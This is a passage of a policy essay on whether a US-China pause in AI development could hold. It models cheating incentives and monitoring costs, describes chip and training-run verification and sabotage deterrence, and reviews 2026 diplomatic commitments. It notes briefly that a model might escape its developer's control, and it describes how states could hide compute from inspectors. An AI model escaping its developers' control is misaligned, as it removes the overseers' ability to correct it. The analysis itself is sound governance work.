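At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. About 81% of the follower's early progress comes from what the leader has already discovered, and fewer of these discoveries are left to draw on as the gap closes.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore makes the same progress in less time, even though the visible gap has not changed.

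| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so after two years both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. In this example, self-interest can support the pause only until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months.

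That is much shorter than some proposals require. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan finds that the terms of an agreement can make the date much earlier or later.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
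| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. With cheap monitoring, the pause holds until month 31.8, when too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

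Matched safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more to spend on preventing it. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than about 27% to the cost of monitoring.

The response window shrinks in this model only because computing power grows. The two governments could therefore keep it from shrinking if they also agreed to stop adding chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge research. But companies would have to give up the growth in services that new chips make possible, which would make the pause more expensive.

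### How far to trust the dates

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence for setting the value of survival or control and describes the inputs as illustrative. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

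The closer rivals are in computing power, the less time they have before the follower catches up. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring, no pause could begin, but one could if monitoring cost half as much.

A pause is also harder to sustain if the leader would probably win a race. If the leader expects 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less by pausing and more by cheating, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. American limits on chip exports to China could therefore make a pause easier or harder to sustain. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time at the start from 12 to 13.5 months. But if the limits also raised the leader's expected share to 55%, the critical window would lengthen by more, from 6.89 to 8.94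 months.

A pause can also fail when a race is so dangerous that the threat to restart isn't credible. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the example. Restarting would then recover only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, in expected control, less than the 0.6 cost of the extra development. A leader that caught the follower cheating would therefore keep waiting, so the follower would have no reason to fear getting caught. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk from a race would be low enough to make the threat credible, and monitoring could then sustain the pause until month 10.4. When a race is less dangerous, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth less. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring only during the first few days.

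Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is affordable, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. At the minimum level of monitoring that deters a breach, a country certain that its rival will comply gains equally from cheating and complying, so the slightest doubt makes cheating the better choice. With more monitoring, a country can be less sure of its rival and still do better by complying. With *m* at 0.045 and a 12-month window, it needs to be about 52% sure that its rival will comply. With *m* at 0.056, it needs to be only 36% sure, but monitoring then costs as much as the pause is worth.

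Deterring a rational cheat also does not protect a country from one that miscalculates. With the cheapest monitoring sufficient for deterrence, a breach still has a 68% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10%, a government would need six times as much monitoring at the start. This would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the government gains from the pause.

### What inspectors could check

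Gan assigns a cost to monitoring without specifying how it would work. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each drawing about a kilowatt, needs about 100 megawatts before cooling, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide from satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also use the public statements and private records of the companies that supply data centres. It also borrows a technique from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their designs. Inspectors would check data centres in the same way, looking for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Cameras could then show whether anyone moved the declared chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment.

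Counting chips does not show how they are used. Ideally, an agreement would ban dangerous AI development directly, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this is impossible for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. It proposes looking for large training runs instead. Inspectors would first rule out computers that could not support one, such as those in people's homes, and then check that nobody was using the rest for one.

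Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed one way to do this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would ask for records that explained the snapshots. They could rerun small parts of the training to test those records. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 2,000 of a country's 100,000 declared chips, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of those 2,000 chips 95% of the time.

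However, sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, and developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites, which are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's successive owners could still work if the sites were fairly small. If thousands of ordinary consumer devices were enough for a forbidden run, checks on AI chips would no longer help much. Whistleblowers might still help, but the Soviet germ weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector revealed its scale, and a delay that long would be too late for a pause with a 12-month window.

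Research is harder to check than training. Better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains, and researchers can test many ideas for them in experiments far smaller than a full training run. A pause also has to allow safety research, which uses the same chips and many of the same methods as capabilities research. Inspectors would sometimes have to decide whether an experiment made a model safer or more capable, and it might do both.

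Hardware-enabled guarantees would move part of the inspection into the chips. In the designs discussed in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a casing meant to detect tampering. The processor could confirm that the chip had kept to agreed limits without revealing what the chip was computing. This would make monitoring cheaper and protect secrets, as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant did. The processor could also block forbidden work, which would prevent some breaches instead of leaving the other country to respond to them.

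Nobody has shown that such a device would withstand a government that could take it apart in its own laboratories for years. Each country would also suspect hidden controls in chips that the other had designed. Nor can we expect China to rely on American chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best American chips they could legally buy while China built up its own chip industry, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The devices would therefore have to go into both countries' chips, and both countries would have to inspect them.

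Older chips would remain a problem. If every new chip carried a device and total computing power doubled every six months, chips without one would provide only a sixteenth of that power after two years. But their number would not have fallen, and a group of chips that can train a dangerous model today could still do so then.

Gan's price for monitoring also omits the risk to national security that Coe and Vaynman emphasise. An inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and how it cools its chips also learns how to disable it. If governments included that risk in the price, monitoring could easily cost twice as much as in Gan's example, and at that price no pause could begin.

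### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Some strategists would exploit that vulnerability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers may soon deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to head Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

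The proposal suits purely self-interested states well because none has to promise anything. A state has a reason to interfere with a rival's project if it fears that the rival will use advanced AI to dominate it or will lose control of the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating methods, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. If the threat works, states avoid provocative projects and nobody has to carry it out.

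A state must first know what its rival is doing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI capabilities grow in steps, and no single step clearly marks a bid for dominance. A rival could train a model across several sites, or improve it using AI systems that do research on the same chips that serve customers. A state might therefore attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion, or wait for certainty and act too late.

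Defenders of deterrence can reply that it doesn't require certainty. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of failure can be enough to deter. Spies may also discover a project that satellites cannot detect. But false alarms weaken deterrence as well as causing harm, because a state has less reason to hold back if it might be sabotaged anyway.

Escalation is the greatest danger. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in either country would be an act of war. Even covert sabotage could lead to escalation, because engineers might blame an enemy for a training run that failed on its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that they are describing incentives and capabilities that states already have, not calling for attacks. They want governments to reduce the risk by setting out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from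 cities.

Some evidence suggests that sabotage need not lead to war. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts trace to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran did not go to war over it. But Iran was much weaker than the United States. It also replaced the machines and expanded its programme. Sabotage may do less lasting damage to AI, since a developer can keep copies of a model in many places.

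A country's threat to sabotage its rival is more credible the worse it thinks letting the rival advance would be. In Gan's example, a country that waits while its rival advances gets a payoff of 0.6. Suppose sabotage would either restore the race, for a payoff of 1.0, or start a war, for a payoff of −10. Sabotage is then better than waiting only if the chance of war is below about 3.6%. If the country instead regarded its rival's victory as a disaster worth −5, it would accept a chance of war of up to about 55%. The rival should take the threat much more seriously in the second case, provided it knows how bad the country thinks losing would be.

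Threats also do not remove the need for agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences as a precedent. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on protecting data centres from attack. But developers need strong security to prevent theft of their models, and much of that security also protects against sabotage. Governments would have to agree on how well to protect their most valuable systems, and on which projects were provocative enough to attack. This would require many of the same negotiations and inspections as a pause.

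Sabotage might be more useful as a backup to an agreement. If restarting a race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to do so, a limited cyberattack might be a more believable response to a breach. The country considering the attack would still have to accept some risk of war.

### What the two governments have agreed

Nothing the United States and China agreed to in 2026 limits how capable AI may become. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

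On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Xi arrived in Washington for a summit three days later. By then the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under Trump, although he was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

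Immediately afterwards, the White House published the written commitments in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published a matching statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each text, the governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule another exchange for November or earlier, and promise a communication channel for incidents. The texts even use different names for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calls AI.

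Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

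In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

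Reuters took this account from Bessent's CNBC interview, in which his wording varied. At one point he spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", which would cover far more than major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

| Subject | Where it appears | What the other side could check |
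|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' September statements | Whether officials meet |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September statements | Whether someone answers, but not whether the other side has hidden an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech | What it receives, but not what the other side withholds |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports of the Shenzhen talks | Nothing until the governments define them |
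| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's account | Very little, because the evidence is inside secret command systems |
| A limit on AI capabilities | Nowhere | Nothing |

Self-interest can easily sustain the September commitments, because they require little. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control helps the recipient protect itself, and may keep the recipient from mistaking an accident for an attack. A government might still stay silent, since a warning reveals a weakness and perhaps a secret project. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". These agreements are shallow by the standard of Downs and his co-authors, so keeping them would be weak evidence that the two governments could keep a pause.

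Talks could still be useful. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some benefit in attending. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled even those talks in 2022, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI incident channel that closed whenever relations deteriorated would be unavailable when a false alarm was most dangerous.

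A verified pause would also require the governments to discuss chips, which so far they have mostly competed over. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls out of the September proposal. The United States then tightened restrictions on advanced chips just before the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance. Neither government has publicly offered to declare how many chips it has, which is the first thing an inspector would need to know.
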